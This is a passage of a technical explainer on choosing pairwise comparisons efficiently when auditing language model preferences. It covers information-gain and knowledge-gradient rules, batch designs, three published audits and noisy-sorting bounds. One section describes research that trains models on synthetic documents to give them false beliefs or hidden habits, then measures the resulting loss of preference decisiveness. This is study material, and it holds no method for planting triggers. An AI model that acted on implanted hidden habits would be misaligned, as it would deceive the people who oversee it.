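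When 200 items are spread evenly over six units, choosing pairs well can save at most about half the calls that random pairs would need to reach the same average variance. The information in a call about a random pair averages 0.128, and no call can carry more than 0.25. Saving half would require every call to concern a near-tie and no error to build up along chains. Stanford's slides mention savings of 80% of annotation costs. When each item has its own score, saving that much over random pairs would require scores spread over about 18 units, so that the top item lost to the bottom one only once in 65 million calls. Larger savings are possible if items share features that predict their scores, or if the auditor wants only an order or a top ten.

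Researchers who train language models on human preferences also have to limit how many comparisons they collect. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses D-optimality to choose comparisons for a method that trains a model directly on people's choices between two answers. It makes the calculation manageable by treating the model as linear in the features of its last layer. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to select training pairs for reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. It recommends balancing pairs that cover new kinds of answers against pairs with moderate differences in reward.

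### Looking one step ahead

The formula for D-optimality calculates p as if the current scores were true, but after only a few answers they may be badly wrong. Bayesian rules instead use a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible scores given the answers so far. For each candidate pair, they calculate how either answer would change the posterior.

The best-known rule maximises expected information gain. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, compute it in three steps. They work out the posterior that would result if item i won and the one that would result if j won. They measure how far each is from the current posterior with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Then they average the two results, weighting each by the probability of that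 answer:

gain = P(i wins) × KL(posterior if i wins ‖ current) + P(j wins) × KL(posterior if j wins ‖ current).

Stanford's slides also give an equivalent form of the expected information gain, based on entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit. The expected information gain is the entropy of the answer as the auditor sees it, minus the average entropy that would remain if the auditor knew the scores. The auditor can learn only this difference, because the remaining entropy comes from the language model's own randomness.

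An auditor can give even odds on two pairs and still learn much more from querying one than the other. In both cases, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. For the first pair, hundreds of calls have already established a gap of almost exactly zero. Knowing the gap perfectly would leave the entropy at 1 bit, so the gain is close to zero. For the second pair, the gap is unknown, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The language model probably has a clear preference, and knowing the gap would reduce the entropy to 0.52 bits on average, so the gain is 0.48 bits.

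A simpler rule ignores the second term and picks the pair whose answer has the highest entropy, so it can't distinguish the two pairs in this example. This omission matters less when the language model's answers are less random, because the second term is then small for most pairs.

A third family of rules starts from the purpose of the audit. Its members use the knowledge gradient, the expected improvement in some measure of success after one more comparison. The auditor chooses the measure, calculates its value after each possible answer, averages the two and subtracts the current value. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, propose three versions:

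- KG-Tau picks the comparison that should change the current ranking most, as measured by Kendall's tau.
- KG-Entropy picks the one that should most reduce uncertainty about each item's rank.
- KG-SSR picks the one that should most increase scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the variance in fitted scores is real and not error.

For KG-SSR, the measure is 1 minus the ratio of the scores' average posterior variance to the variance of their posterior means. It approaches 1 when the items' scores are far apart relative to the remaining uncertainty.

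All these rules take a lot of computing if the auditor refits the model for every possible answer. With 200 items, each step would require 39,800 refits, two per pair. Jayasinghe and colleagues avoid the refits by treating the posterior as a normal distribution and updating its means and covariances with a formula. Mikhailiuk and colleagues' algorithm, ASAP, reduces the computing by evaluating the information gain mainly for closely matched pairs. The chance that ASAP evaluates a pair is proportional to the predicted probability that the weaker item wins, scaled so that every item keeps at least one candidate pair.

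Several earlier algorithms saved time by updating only the scores of the two items in the latest comparison, which ignores indirect evidence. If item A has beaten B and B then loses to a weak item C, A's win over B is weaker evidence of A's quality than it seemed. ASAP recomputes the scores of all items from all the answers each time. Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested it against seven other methods, on simulated sets of 20 items and on real judgements of image and video quality, and found that it gave the most accurate scores. Its lead over methods with partial updates grew with the number of comparisons.

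### Choosing many pairs at once

Choosing one pair at a time is slow when a language model judge can answer hundreds of calls at once. If a call takes five seconds, 39,800 calls in sequence take 55 hours. An auditor who sends them in 100 batches of 398 waits less than ten minutes for the answers, if the provider allows that many parallel calls. But the answers within a batch can't influence the choice of other pairs in that batch.

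Taking the pairs with the highest expected gain makes a poor batch. If the auditor knows little about one item, nearly all the top pairs may include it, and their answers would largely repeat one another. *Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a minimum spanning tree. It gives each pair a weight that falls as its expected information gain rises, then selects the spanning tree with the lowest total weight. For 200 items, this yields 199 pairs, or 398 calls with both presentation orders. The batch includes every item and connects the whole comparison graph on its own.

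Depending on the test budget, Li and colleagues' algorithm selects either a tree or just the single pair with the highest gain. ASAP uses the same kind of tree, with each pair's weight set to one over its expected information gain. Mikhailiuk and colleagues add that choosing pairs in batches can be more accurate as well as faster, because it prevents a few items from getting most of the comparisons.

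When the auditor is equally unsure about all items, information gain is highest for pairs with close scores, and the minimum spanning tree is a path linking each item to the next in the current ranking. Using the same path for every batch would let large errors build up between distant items, as in the 200-item example. Re-estimating the scores between batches helps because items with similar scores keep changing places and get new neighbours. The auditor can also add a few random pairs to each batch as a safeguard.

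### Which rule recovers the ranking best

Jayasinghe and colleagues compared six rules in simulations published in October 2026: the three knowledge-gradient rules, the entropy rule, random selection, and a rule that avoids repeating pairs. They did not test expected information gain. The simulations covered 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item, with 50 runs for each combination.

The true scores came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 and extreme values cut off. For each comparison, the program added fresh noise to both items' scores and declared the higher one the winner. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, ranged from 0.0001, at which the better item practically always wins, to 10. The researchers measured error as the share of pairs that the fitted ranking puts in the wrong order, which equals (1 − tau)/2. They also counted how often a significance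 test showed that one method was worse than another.

The entropy rule performed best at every noise level up to σ = 5. At σ = 5, KG-SSR came second, KG-Tau third and KG-Entropy last. The entropy rule's lead shrank as the noise grew, and at σ = 10 KG-SSR did better on all three of the study's measures: average error, the number of settings in which no other method did significantly better, and the total number of significant losses.

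For 10 items and 100 comparisons, the study gives median errors for the two best rules. It also reports how many answers could be replaced by coin tosses before the median error exceeded 10%.

| Noise (σ) | Error, entropy rule | Error, KG-SSR | Coin tosses tolerated, entropy rule | Coin tosses tolerated, KG-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 30% | 20% |
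| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 20% | 0% |

The differences are small. Ten items form 45 pairs, so an error of 0.09 means four pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.07 means three. KG-SSR's advantage at the highest noise level is therefore a single pair, and it disappears when a fifth of the answers are replaced with random ones. In that test, the entropy rule still kept its error within 10%, but KG-SSR did not.

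Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that at high noise the entropy rule selects pairs whose outcomes are unreliable. The formula for expected information gain supports this explanation, because it subtracts the randomness that would remain if the scores were known. The entropy rule leaves out this term, which grows with σ. A rule that includes it might do well at both low and high noise.

The best rule also depends on what the auditor reports. The researchers tested how well each rule recovered the full probability distribution of every item's rank, scoring each rule on the item it got most wrong. By this measure the entropy rule was clearly best at σ = 10, even though KG-SSR produced the better ranking there. The two were close at σ = 1.25 and 2.5. An auditor might therefore choose KG-SSR to publish only a ranking of noisy preferences, but would do better with the entropy rule if the report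 also includes how certain each rank is.

Auditors can estimate the noise level of an audit by repeating calls. With ten calls per pair, the language model's answers would be unanimous for roughly a third of the pairs at σ = 10 and about 60% at σ = 5. In Autenrieth's audit of tutoring scenarios, answers were unanimous for 74% of pairs, which suggests a noise level between 2.5 and 5, where the entropy rule performed best. But those scenarios were designed to differ sharply, so audits of more similar items may be noisier. Two hundred items spread evenly over six Bradley-Terry units would be about as noisy as the study's highest level.

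The rules also differed in how many pairs they used. With 15 items and 450 comparisons at σ = 5, the entropy rule selected only 49% of the 105 pairs and KG-SSR about 66%, while KG-Tau and KG-Entropy covered 99%. Low coverage matters in theory because Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their fitted scores converge to the true ones only if the rule keeps selecting every pair. They restored the guarantee by sometimes choosing a pair at random. When one choice in five was random, coverage rose to 72% for the entropy rule and 81% for KG-SSR.

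Without the random choices, the final error was about the same or slightly lower. This fits the results on optimal designs, where the best design can leave out most pairs. The proof's condition is also stricter than the connected comparison graph that a Bradley-Terry model needs. Random pairs are still worth some of the queries in a real audit, because they can reveal answers that no single set of scores explains.

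Jayasinghe and colleagues also ran all six rules with an older Bayesian method, which estimates each pair's preference probability directly instead of giving every item a score. The Bradley-Terry version had fewer significant losses at every noise level. Without common scores, the entropy rule may select a pair just because it hasn't been compared yet, even if one of the two items has lost to everything else. In a Bradley-Terry model, those losses lower the item's score.

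These simulations differ from language model audits in scale and in noise. The largest had 25 items, and 200 items have 66 times as many pairs. The simulated noise was also independent across comparisons, whereas noise persists when the same prompt is repeated to a language model. The entropy rule repeatedly selects near-ties, so with fixed wording it could use much of the query budget on repeated answers that it counts as new evidence. Limiting the number of calls per pair would prevent this.

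## Adaptive sampling in published studies of language model preferences

Three audits of real language models, published in 2025 and 2026, use earlier answers to choose later pairs. None reports how well random pairs would have done with the same number of queries, so readers can judge the savings only indirectly. The earliest, by Mazeika and colleagues, ranks 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. It selects pairs with two simple filters and doesn't calculate expected information gain.

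### The algorithm in *Utility Engineering*

The algorithm works in rounds, with these default settings:

1. Draw a random graph in which every outcome has two partners. Ask the language model about each of these pairs and fit a Thurstone model to the answers.
2. List every pair that the model has not yet compared. For each one, calculate the difference between the two fitted means and the total number of comparisons the two outcomes have had.
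3. Keep the pairs that are in the lowest 10% by difference and also in the lowest 20% by number of comparisons. If too few pass, multiply both thresholds by 1.5.
4. Pick 500 of these pairs at random. If there are fewer than 500, fill the batch with other random pairs.
5. Ask about the batch, refit the Thurstone model to all the answers, and return to step 2.

Mazeika and colleagues sample about 2N log₂N pairs for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes, they give this as 8,965 pairs, or 7% of all possible pairs, though drawing them in whole batches of 500 raises the number to 9,000. They ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each presentation order, so 8,965 pairs take 179,300 calls.

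The two filters roughly imitate D-optimal design by selecting pairs whose answer is hard to predict, because their means are close, and pairs where the gap between those means is uncertain, because there are few earlier comparisons. Drawing the batch at random from the pairs that pass also prevents one poorly known outcome from filling the batch.

The first filter uses only the means, although the Thurstone model also fits a variance for every outcome. The filter therefore treats two pairs alike if the means in each differ by 1, even though the language model picks the better outcome 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5 and only 64% of the time when both are 2.

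Another weakness is that the starting graph is usually disconnected. When every outcome has exactly two partners, the graph consists of closed loops, and a random graph of this kind on 500 outcomes has more than one loop about 92% of the time. No comparison connects the loops, so the first fit cannot put their scores on a common scale. The next batch will usually connect them, but it is chosen using poor estimates of which outcomes are close. Giving each outcome three partners would connect the graph almost every time, but would require 250 more pairs.

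The algorithm never repeats a pair, so each outcome is compared with about 36 different others. Even if these were always its nearest neighbours, they would extend about 18 places in each direction along the ranking. This limits the build-up of error that makes a simple path unsuitable for long lists.

The defaults are less efficient for shorter lists. For 200 items, they give 200 starting pairs and six batches of 500, a total of 3,200 pairs, or 16% of the 19,900 possible. At 20 calls each, that is 64,000 calls, whereas asking about every pair once in each order takes only 39,800. The adaptive rule reduces the number of pairs by a factor of six, but the repeats increase the number of calls per pair by a factor of ten.

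Mazeika and colleagues chose 20 responses per pair after preliminary experiments and say that more would barely change the utilities. They don't say how much less accurate the utilities would be with fewer responses. In a separate test, GPT-4o's mean utilities were more sensitive to the number of responses than to the temperature, so collecting fewer responses per pair without adding pairs could make the utilities somewhat less accurate.

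### Predictions used as data

An optional last step adds pseudolabels. The fitted Thurstone model predicts an answer for every pair the language model wasn't asked about. The analyst adds the sufficiently confident predictions to the data as though they were answers, then refits the Thurstone model one last time. Mazeika and colleagues don't specify the confidence threshold, or whether a pseudolabel records the predicted probability or a certain win.

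A pseudolabel adds no new information about the language model. If it records the predicted probability, a maximum likelihood fit doesn't change, because the scores already match the prediction. If it records a certain win, the fit moves the scores further apart.

Suppose item A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then puts A and C 4 units apart and predicts that A beats C 98% of the time. Adding a result in which A beats C 100% of the time, with the same weight as each real pair, increases the gap to 4.3. The items stay in the same order, but the larger gap would distort an exchange rate.

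Pseudolabels can also entrench mistakes. If a few lucky answers give an outcome too high a score, the predictions for its other pairs repeat the error, and the final fit counts those predictions as further evidence for that score. With 8,965 real pairs and 115,785 unasked ones, pseudolabels could outnumber real data by almost 13 to 1, and standard errors that count them as real answers would be far too small.

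Held-out accuracy remains a fair test as long as the held-out pairs have real answers. Mazeika and colleagues always evaluate on randomly sampled pairs kept out of the fit. An auditor who uses pseudolabels should still publish the scores from before that step, since only those are based entirely on the language model's choices.

### The claim about random sampling

In both the February 2025 and NeurIPS versions of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues write that their strategy is more accurate than random sampling for the same number of queries, but neither version gives numbers to support this claim. The February version refers to Appendix B, which describes the algorithm but does not compare it with random sampling. The NeurIPS version refers to Appendix F, which adds the default settings but still no comparison.

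The paper shows that a small share of the pairs is enough to predict the rest. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0% of its held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. But this doesn't show that the adaptive rule was responsible, because randomly chosen pairs might have worked nearly as well.

A rough calculation suggests that they would. Suppose the scores are spread evenly over six Bradley-Terry units and the noise in each call is independent. Each outcome takes part in about 720 calls. If its partners were random, its score would have a standard error of about 0.10, and the fitted ranking would put about 1.9% of all pairs in the wrong order. Halving the variance, which is about the most that choosing pairs well can achieve here, would reduce this to 1.4%. The misordered pairs are mostly near-ties, which no ranking predicts well, so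 held-out accuracy would differ even less.

The choice of pairs matters more when the budget is small. By the same calculation, making one call per pair instead of twenty would leave about 8% of pairs in the wrong order with random partners and 6% with the better design. A fair test of the algorithm would therefore compare it with random pairs at several budgets, including some much smaller than 179,300 calls.

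### A preference audit as a test for damage

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (October 2026), Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues use adaptive comparisons to check whether training has damaged a language model. They train models on synthetic documents that give them false beliefs or hidden habits. One method trains the finished model directly. The other, which they call grafting, trains an earlier version of the model and adds the resulting weight changes to the finished one. Either method can blur preferences unrelated to the documents.

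The audit compares 500 items. In each of five rounds, every item gets five partners, which makes 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the 124,750 possible pairs. The program shows the two items in each pair in random order and reads the probabilities of the two answers directly. If each comparison takes one reading, the audit needs about a fourteenth of the calls that Mazeika and colleagues make for the same number of items. Most of this reduction comes from not repeating comparisons, since the audit covers more pairs than they do.

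Nutter and colleagues then fit a Thurstone model in which every item has a variance of 1, so they estimate only the means. They use the fitted preference probabilities pᵢⱼ to calculate what they call decisiveness, the average of |2pᵢⱼ − 1| over all 124,750 pairs. It is 0 if the language model is indifferent between all items and 1 if every choice is certain. The table gives decisiveness as a percentage. The results for the first two language models are averages over four hidden habits, while the result for the third is for a single habit.

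| Language model | Before training | After direct training | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

These figures depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. At least nine-tenths of the pairs in each average were never shown to the model, so their probabilities come only from the fit.

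To get confidence intervals, Nutter and colleagues draw 500 items at random with replacement, refit the scores to the comparisons among the drawn items, and recalculate decisiveness. They repeat this 1,000 times, using the same draws for the models they are comparing. On average, a draw includes about 63% of the items, so it keeps about 40% of the compared pairs, some with extra weight.

They list several things that the intervals leave out:

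- **The choice of pairs.** The intervals take the comparison graph as given. A second audit would show pairs in different orders, get slightly different early scores and so choose different pairs. The intervals don't include this variation.
- **Differences between training runs.** Training the same model again could change its decisiveness. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash result is the most exposed, because it comes from a single training seed and the two methods differ by only 6.6 points.
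- **Order effects.** The intervals don't correct for position bias, which shrinks the fitted gaps even when the auditor balances the orders. If training made a model more biased towards one position, the model would look less decisive even if it preferred the same items as strongly as before.

The intervals also assume that the items are exchangeable, meaning that any other sample from the same population would have served equally well, and they are not adjusted for the number of comparisons between models. A different choice of pairs is unlikely to eliminate the gap of almost 32 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Checking smaller differences requires repeating the whole audit with a new selection of pairs each time.

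Reading probabilities directly is risky because the model may be unlikely to give any of the permitted answers. Nutter and colleagues examined this with separate questions about whether people, places and things are real. The two permitted answers together had a median probability below 5% for four of the seven question forms with Qwen3-14B and five of the seven with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then sampled eight replies to each question and had another language model classify them. Results from the two methods had an overall correlation of 0.974, but sampling usually showed sharper differences between real and unreal things. The preference audit uses the same normalisation, so a pilot with sampled answers would be a sensible check there.

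### Two hundred films

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, August 2026) audited the film preferences of eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. It used 200 films, the same number of items as the running example. Eighty were critically acclaimed, 80 were commercial successes and 40 were both. The prompt gave two titles in random order, with their release years, and asked which film the model preferred. The temperature was 0.

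Each run has 4,000 comparisons, divided into three phases:

1. The first phase aims for at least 15 comparisons per film, which takes about 1,500 comparisons if the program spreads them evenly.
2. The second phase pairs films with similar current Bradley-Terry scores.
3. The third phase spends the remaining budget around boundaries in the ranking, especially within the top quarter.

Jee and Shaw ran this procedure five times for each model and averaged the scores, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model. In direct match-ups, every model preferred acclaimed films to commercial successes, with win rates from 65.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 87.8% for GPT-5.4. The program disproportionately selected close match-ups, so the preference for acclaimed films is probably stronger across all 6,400 possible match-ups between the two groups.

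To check stability, they compared the rankings from separate runs using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average for each model ranged from 0.831 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.925 for GPT-5.4 Nano, above the threshold of 0.80 they had set in advance. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs order 18% of pairs differently for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Averaging five runs removes much of this random error.

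Rewording the question had little further effect. For the four larger models, rankings from three wordings, using "prefer", "like" and "taste", had average correlations between 0.843 and 0.884, within the range for repeated runs with a single wording. Asking instead which film to recommend to a general audience produced very different rankings, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.31.

Jee and Shaw acknowledge that films which do well early get more comparisons, so a run's ranking could depend on its first few answers. They argue that the runs would disagree if chance early results determined the ranking. The runs' agreement is good evidence against large random effects, but it can't rule out a bias that all five share, such as one caused by giving successful films more comparisons. A run with randomly chosen pairs would help detect such a bias.

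To test the scores on held-out data, the film study split the compared pairs into five parts, fitted the scores to four and predicted the fifth. Accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 83.0%, or 82% to 90% of the maximum calculated from the consistency of each model's answers. GPT-4o's accuracy in *Utility Engineering* was higher, at 92.0%, but Mazeika and colleagues held out random pairs. The film study's held-out pairs came from a design that selects for close contests, which are harder to predict.

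The film study used slightly more comparisons than it would have needed to ask about every pair once. Its 200 films form 19,900 pairs. A single run saves queries, since it uses only 4,000 comparisons per model, but the published scores average five runs, which brings the total to 20,000 per model. Across all eight models, the study used 160,000 comparisons, while asking about every pair once would have taken 159,200.

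The adaptive comparisons may still have been more informative than one pass through all the pairs, because they more often pair closely matched options. But this advantage depends on the answers being independent, and at temperature 0 the answers barely varied. When Jee and Shaw put the same comparisons to each model ten times, between 95.9% and 100% of the replies matched the majority answer, so repeating a pair in the same order adds almost no information.

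The five runs must have included many repeats. Even five independent random samples of 4,000 pairs would cover only about 13,400 different pairs, so about 6,600 of the 20,000 comparisons would be repeats. Runs that keep returning to the same closely matched pairs would probably cover even fewer.

Asking about every pair once would also have allowed simpler analyses. Each film would have been compared with all 199 others, so its win rate would estimate its Borda score without a Bradley-Terry model. Jee and Shaw could have checked all 1,313,400 trios of films for circular choices, instead of only those whose three pairs the program selected. They could still have checked stability by randomly dividing the pairs into five sets of 3,980 and fitting each set separately.

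### How much direct evidence exists

The number of pairs an audit skips can be a misleading measure of how many queries it saves. The table compares the number of queries each audit uses for one language model with the number needed to go through all the pairs once.

| Audit | All pairs | Comparisons | Calls or readings | Cost relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 124,750 | 8,965 | 179,300 | 1.44 |
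| Nutter and colleagues | 124,750 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 0.10 |
| Jee and Shaw | 19,900 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.01 |

Only the audit by Nutter and colleagues uses fewer calls than one pass, and it doesn't show that its adaptive rule was needed. Choosing 12,500 pairs at random would have taken the same number of calls. To measure the saving from adaptive choice, a study has to find how many random pairs give the same accuracy, with the same number of calls per pair and the same method of fitting the scores.

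The only direct evidence for such a saving in these three audits is one claim without published figures. Simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues compare adaptive rules with random selection, but only on short lists and without the persistent noise of a real language model.

Researchers could fill this gap without new model calls. Autenrieth's exhaustive audit of tutoring scenarios, for example, has ten answers for every pair. A program could replay these answers, revealing one only when a selection rule selects that pair. After every few hundred answers, it would fit a ranking and compare it with the ranking from the full data. Repeating the test with randomly chosen pairs would show how many answers each method needs to reach a given Kendall's tau.

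The replay would have to draw recorded answers without replacement and stop using a pair after its tenth answer, so that no rule gets more data than the audit collected. Half of the answers should also be reserved for the reference ranking, with only the other half used in the replay. Otherwise, the two rankings would share some random errors, and both methods would look more accurate than they are.

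## Ranking by sorting and by elimination

The rules in these three audits pick sensible pairs, but nobody has proved what their sample complexity is, meaning the number of comparisons they need to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Such proofs exist for two families of algorithm, sorting and elimination. Sorting algorithms compare an item with a few others and infer how it ranks against the rest by transitivity. Elimination algorithms estimate every item's Borda score and stop asking about an item once its place is clear.

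### Merge sort and quicksort with noisy answers

Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which combines sorting with a sequential test for each pair, notes that merging r items takes at most r − 1 comparisons whatever the answers. Sorting 200 items therefore takes at most 1,345 comparisons, close to the theoretical minimum of 1,246.

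Quicksort picks a random item as the pivot, compares every other item with it, and then sorts the winners and the losers separately in the same way. With consistent answers, it takes 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n comparisons on average, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 200 items that is about 1,563, which is more than merge sort needs, but all comparisons with one pivot can run in a single batch. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) counts calls to the language model instead of comparisons and favours quicksort.

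A wrong answer spreads to pairs that the algorithm never compares. Suppose quicksort compares the item in place 150 with a pivot in place 50, and the language model wrongly prefers the item. The item then lands just ahead of the pivot, and also ahead of the 99 items between them, so one wrong answer puts 100 pairs in the wrong order. As Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, prove, the damage always equals the distance in places between the item and the pivot. If every answer is wrong with the same small probability p, the expected number of misordered pairs is approximately

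p × (n² + 3n − 2(n + 1)Hₙ).

With 200 items and an error rate of 1%, quicksort puts 382 pairs in the wrong order, or 1.9% of all pairs. Asking about every pair once would get 1% of them wrong but take thirteen times as many calls.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the most damaging mistakes, which misorder items far apart in the ranking, are the least common. If the 200 items are spread evenly over six units, the language model picks the worse of two items in 5% of calls when they are 100 places apart and in 43% when they are ten places apart. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) builds on Ailon's theorem that, in this case, quicksort puts any two items in the right order with the same probability as one direct comparison, even if it never compares them. A single sort therefore misorders as many pairs as comparing all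 19,900 pairs directly would. In the running example, that is about 18.5% of pairs, or a Kendall's tau of 0.63.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of calls (1,563) on random pairs would misorder only about 12%. The sorted order does worse because it ignores much of the information in the answers. Maystre and Grossglauser therefore use sorting only to choose the pairs. They sort the items repeatedly until the budget runs out, discard the sorted orders, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the answers.

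This works because quicksort often compares items with similar scores. If the answers followed the true order, its comparisons in the running example would carry an average of 0.21 units of Fisher information, compared with 0.128 for random pairs. A fit after one sort would then misorder roughly 10% of pairs. With 39,800 calls, enough for 25 sorts, it would misorder about 2.0%, while a fit to random pairs would misorder 2.6%. Noisy answers make quicksort compare items with more distant scores, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

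Maystre and Grossglauser found larger savings in simulations with 200 items, where repeated sorting did nearly as well as Bayesian rules and much better than random pairs. But their scores were spread over about 40 units, so most random pairs had a near-certain answer. Two tests used more realistic preferences:

- **Sushi.** The researchers drew answers from 5,000 people's rankings of 100 kinds of sushi. After one complete sort, which took just under 1,000 comparisons, sorting matched the Bayesian rules. A rule that always chose the pair with the closest scores got worse over time, because it kept returning to a few near-ties.
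- **Animated images.** They fitted scores to website visitors' votes on which of 6,120 images better express happiness, then simulated new answers from those scores. Merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs. Comparing each item only with its two nearest neighbours gave errors more than five times as large as random pairs did after a million comparisons. A path design has the same weakness on long lists.

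Sorting also takes almost no computing. With 1,000 items, the Bayesian rules needed 40 to 71 seconds to choose one pair.

A sort that runs out of model calls halfway can give a very poor ranking. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) had the language model Flan-T5-XL pick the ten most relevant of 100 documents for a search query. They compared three sorting algorithms with an active algorithm that searches only for the top items. The table shows how well the top ten matched human relevance ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The initial order from a keyword search, before any model calls, scored 49.3.

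| Calls | Quicksort | Bubble sort | Heapsort | Active search for the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.9 | 49.3 | 6.8 | 30.1 |
| 300 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| 500 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 67.0 |

Heapsort was the best method at 500 calls, but at 100 and 300 calls its unfinished order was far worse than its starting order. An auditor with a fixed number of calls should therefore fit scores to the answers instead of reporting an unfinished sort. The active algorithm did best at 300 calls, but sorting was often better when it could finish. Across seven sets of search tasks, bubble sort had an average score of 60.4 with 941 calls per task, and the active algorithm had an average score of 55.8 with 399.

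### What a near-tie costs

To guarantee a correct order, an algorithm has to limit the chance of error in every comparison it relies on. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, and Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, use nearly the same routine for this. It repeats a comparison until one item has a lead too large to be chance. If neither item gets that far, the majority decides after

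m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

calls, where δ is the permitted chance of error and ε is the smallest distance from one half that the auditor wants to detect.

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this cap keeps the chance of a wrong majority at or below δ/2 for any preference at least ε away from one half. In Ren and colleagues' version, the other half of δ covers the risk of stopping early with the wrong item ahead. A preference of 0.55 therefore takes up to 738 calls at 95% confidence, compared with 600 for a simple majority vote.

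| Preference probability | Approximate distance in places, 200 items over six units | Cap on calls at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 28 | 47 |
| 0.60 | 13 | 185 |
| 0.55 | 7 | 738 |
| 0.5075 | 1 | about 32,500 |

The caps apply if the auditor knows how close the pair is. An auditor who doesn't know might set the cap at 738 in case the preference is only 0.55. If it is actually 0.80, the routine will usually stop after about 70 calls, which is more than three times the 21 the pair required but less than a tenth of the cap.

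The last row takes the most calls because an exact order of the 200 items requires settling 199 pairs of neighbours. In this example, each pair is a near-tie that could take 32,500 calls.

### Repetition and noisy binary search

The simplest way to make a sorting algorithm reliable is to repeat every comparison and take the majority answer. Suppose each call has an 80% chance of being right for any pair. Merge sort will return the exact order with at least 95% probability if each of its 1,345 comparisons has at most a 1 in 26,900 chance of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, 57 calls per comparison are enough, or 76,665 in total. Longer lists need more comparisons and more repeats of each, so the total grows in proportion to n log² n for a list of n items.

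Noisy binary search avoids most of this repetition. Ordinary binary search inserts an item into a sorted list of 199 by comparing it with the middle item, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on for up to eight steps. If each answer is right 80% of the time, all eight are right only 17% of the time, and one mistake permanently sends the item to the wrong part of the list.

Before narrowing the range further, a noisy binary search compares the item with the two ends of the current range. If the item seems to lie outside, the search returns to the previous, wider range. Once only one gap is left, the search keeps checking its two ends and inserts the item when enough checks agree. Because later answers correct earlier mistakes, each step needs only a fixed number of calls, however long the list, and the total number of calls for sorting n items grows in proportion to n log n.

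Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact minimum for long lists when every call is wrong with the same probability p:

n log₂n × [ 1/(1 − h(p)) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ].

Here h(p) is the entropy of an error in bits, so a call carries 1 − h(p) bits. The part of the formula with the entropy is the number of calls needed to find the order. The other part is the number needed to confirm it, because an order is correct only if every pair of neighbours is correct. For 200 items, the formula gives roughly 6,800 calls if answers are 80% reliable and 264,000 if they are 55% reliable. The first figure is about an eleventh of the number plain repetition needs.

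These figures assume that repeated calls are independent. Gu and Xu also cite work on sorting when an algorithm can compare each pair only once. No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order, but if fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong, the best algorithms can still place every item within a distance proportional to log n of its true position. An auditor who repeats a fixed prompt at temperature 0 faces much the same limits, because the repeats add almost no information.

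A single error rate for all pairs is also unrealistic, since near-ties are much noisier than lopsided pairs. Ren and colleagues allow every pair its own preference probability and don't require the auditor to know any of them. Their algorithm guesses how far an item is from its closest rival and tries to insert it by noisy binary search. If the guess is too optimistic, the search will most likely report that it is unsure instead of choosing a wrong place, and the algorithm tries again with a smaller guess. Up to a constant factor, the total number of comparisons is at most the sum over all items of

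(1/Δᵢ²) × ( ln ln(1/Δᵢ) + ln(n/δ) ),

where Δᵢ is the distance from one half of item i's closest preference probability. Ren and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm that works for all preference probabilities can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof of optimality assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if i ranks above j and j above k, the model prefers i to k at least as strongly as it prefers i to j or j to k.

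For the 200 items, the sum is about 35 million at 95% confidence. The constant factor is unknown, but finding an exact order would clearly take far more calls than the 199,000 in the exhaustive audit. Asking the model to pick its favourite from a longer list doesn't solve this problem, because Ren and colleagues prove the same lower bound, up to a constant factor, for lists of any length under the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several items.

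### Eliminating items by Borda score

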